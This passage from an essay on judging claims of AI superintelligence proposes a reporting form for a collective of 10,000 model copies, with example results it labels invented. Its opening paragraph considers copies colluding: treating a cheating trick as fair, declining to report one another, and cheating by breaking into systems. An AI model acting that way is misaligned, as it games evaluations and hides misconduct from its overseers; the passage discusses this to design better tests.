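A lack of complaints would not be very reassuring. Copies of one model may all classify the same trick as fair, and an agent that relies on the others' help has some incentive not to report it. The assessor could test this by planting an obvious fault in a practice round and counting how many agents report it, use it or ignore it.

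If she finds cheating, she should discard the affected scores, repair the test and run it again with new tasks. She should also report the cheating, because it may show considerable skill at breaking into computer systems, which matters to anyone who plans to use the collective. But it is not evidence that the collective can do the tasks it cheated on.

### A reporting form

Calling a system "superintelligent" leaves out most of what a reader needs to check the claim. A short form can record the choices behind the verdict. The results in this example are invented.

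| Entry | What the assessor records | Example: the 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Every model, store, tool and person that contributes cognitive work, and how she checked | One frozen model in 10,000 copies, including the planner, with a shared file store. Technicians follow written instructions. No outside agents, according to two checks of network traffic during the test |
| Budget | Money, computing and time for each task, with the date, and what the comparison systems received | $90 million and one year for each task, at November 2026 prices. A group of 10,000 isolated copies received the same money and time |
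| Human standard | Which humans, how many, for how long and with what technology, and how she estimated their performance | 30,000 experts for ten years with 2010 technology, from forecasts that specialists made before the test. The system has a tenth of the time |
| Breadth | How she chose the families of tasks, the worst result in each, and the families in which the system failed | 60 families drawn at random. Above the standard in 21, mostly in software and mathematics. Furthest below it in negotiation and experimental biology |
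| Self-improvement | What changed, who caused it, whether it lasted and whether gains are getting faster | The weights did not change. The copies' own notes raised the success rate on software projects by 6 points in a year. No evidence yet on whether the next gain will come faster |

On these results, the collective is not superintelligent by the organisational standard, because it falls short in 39 of the 60 families. The same form works for other standards. If the collective beat every individual in 52 families, for example, a reader could see the eight exceptions and ask whether the jobs were so large that any big group would have won.

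Self-improvement has its own entry because it does not affect the verdict on the day of the test. A system can count as superintelligent on this form, though not on Chojecki's scale, even if its self-improvement entry is blank. Readers can use the entry to judge how long the verdict is likely to last. If the copies' notes add about 6 points a year, a new test after a year may be soon enough. If the second gain of 6 points takes only three months, the assessor should test the collective again at once.
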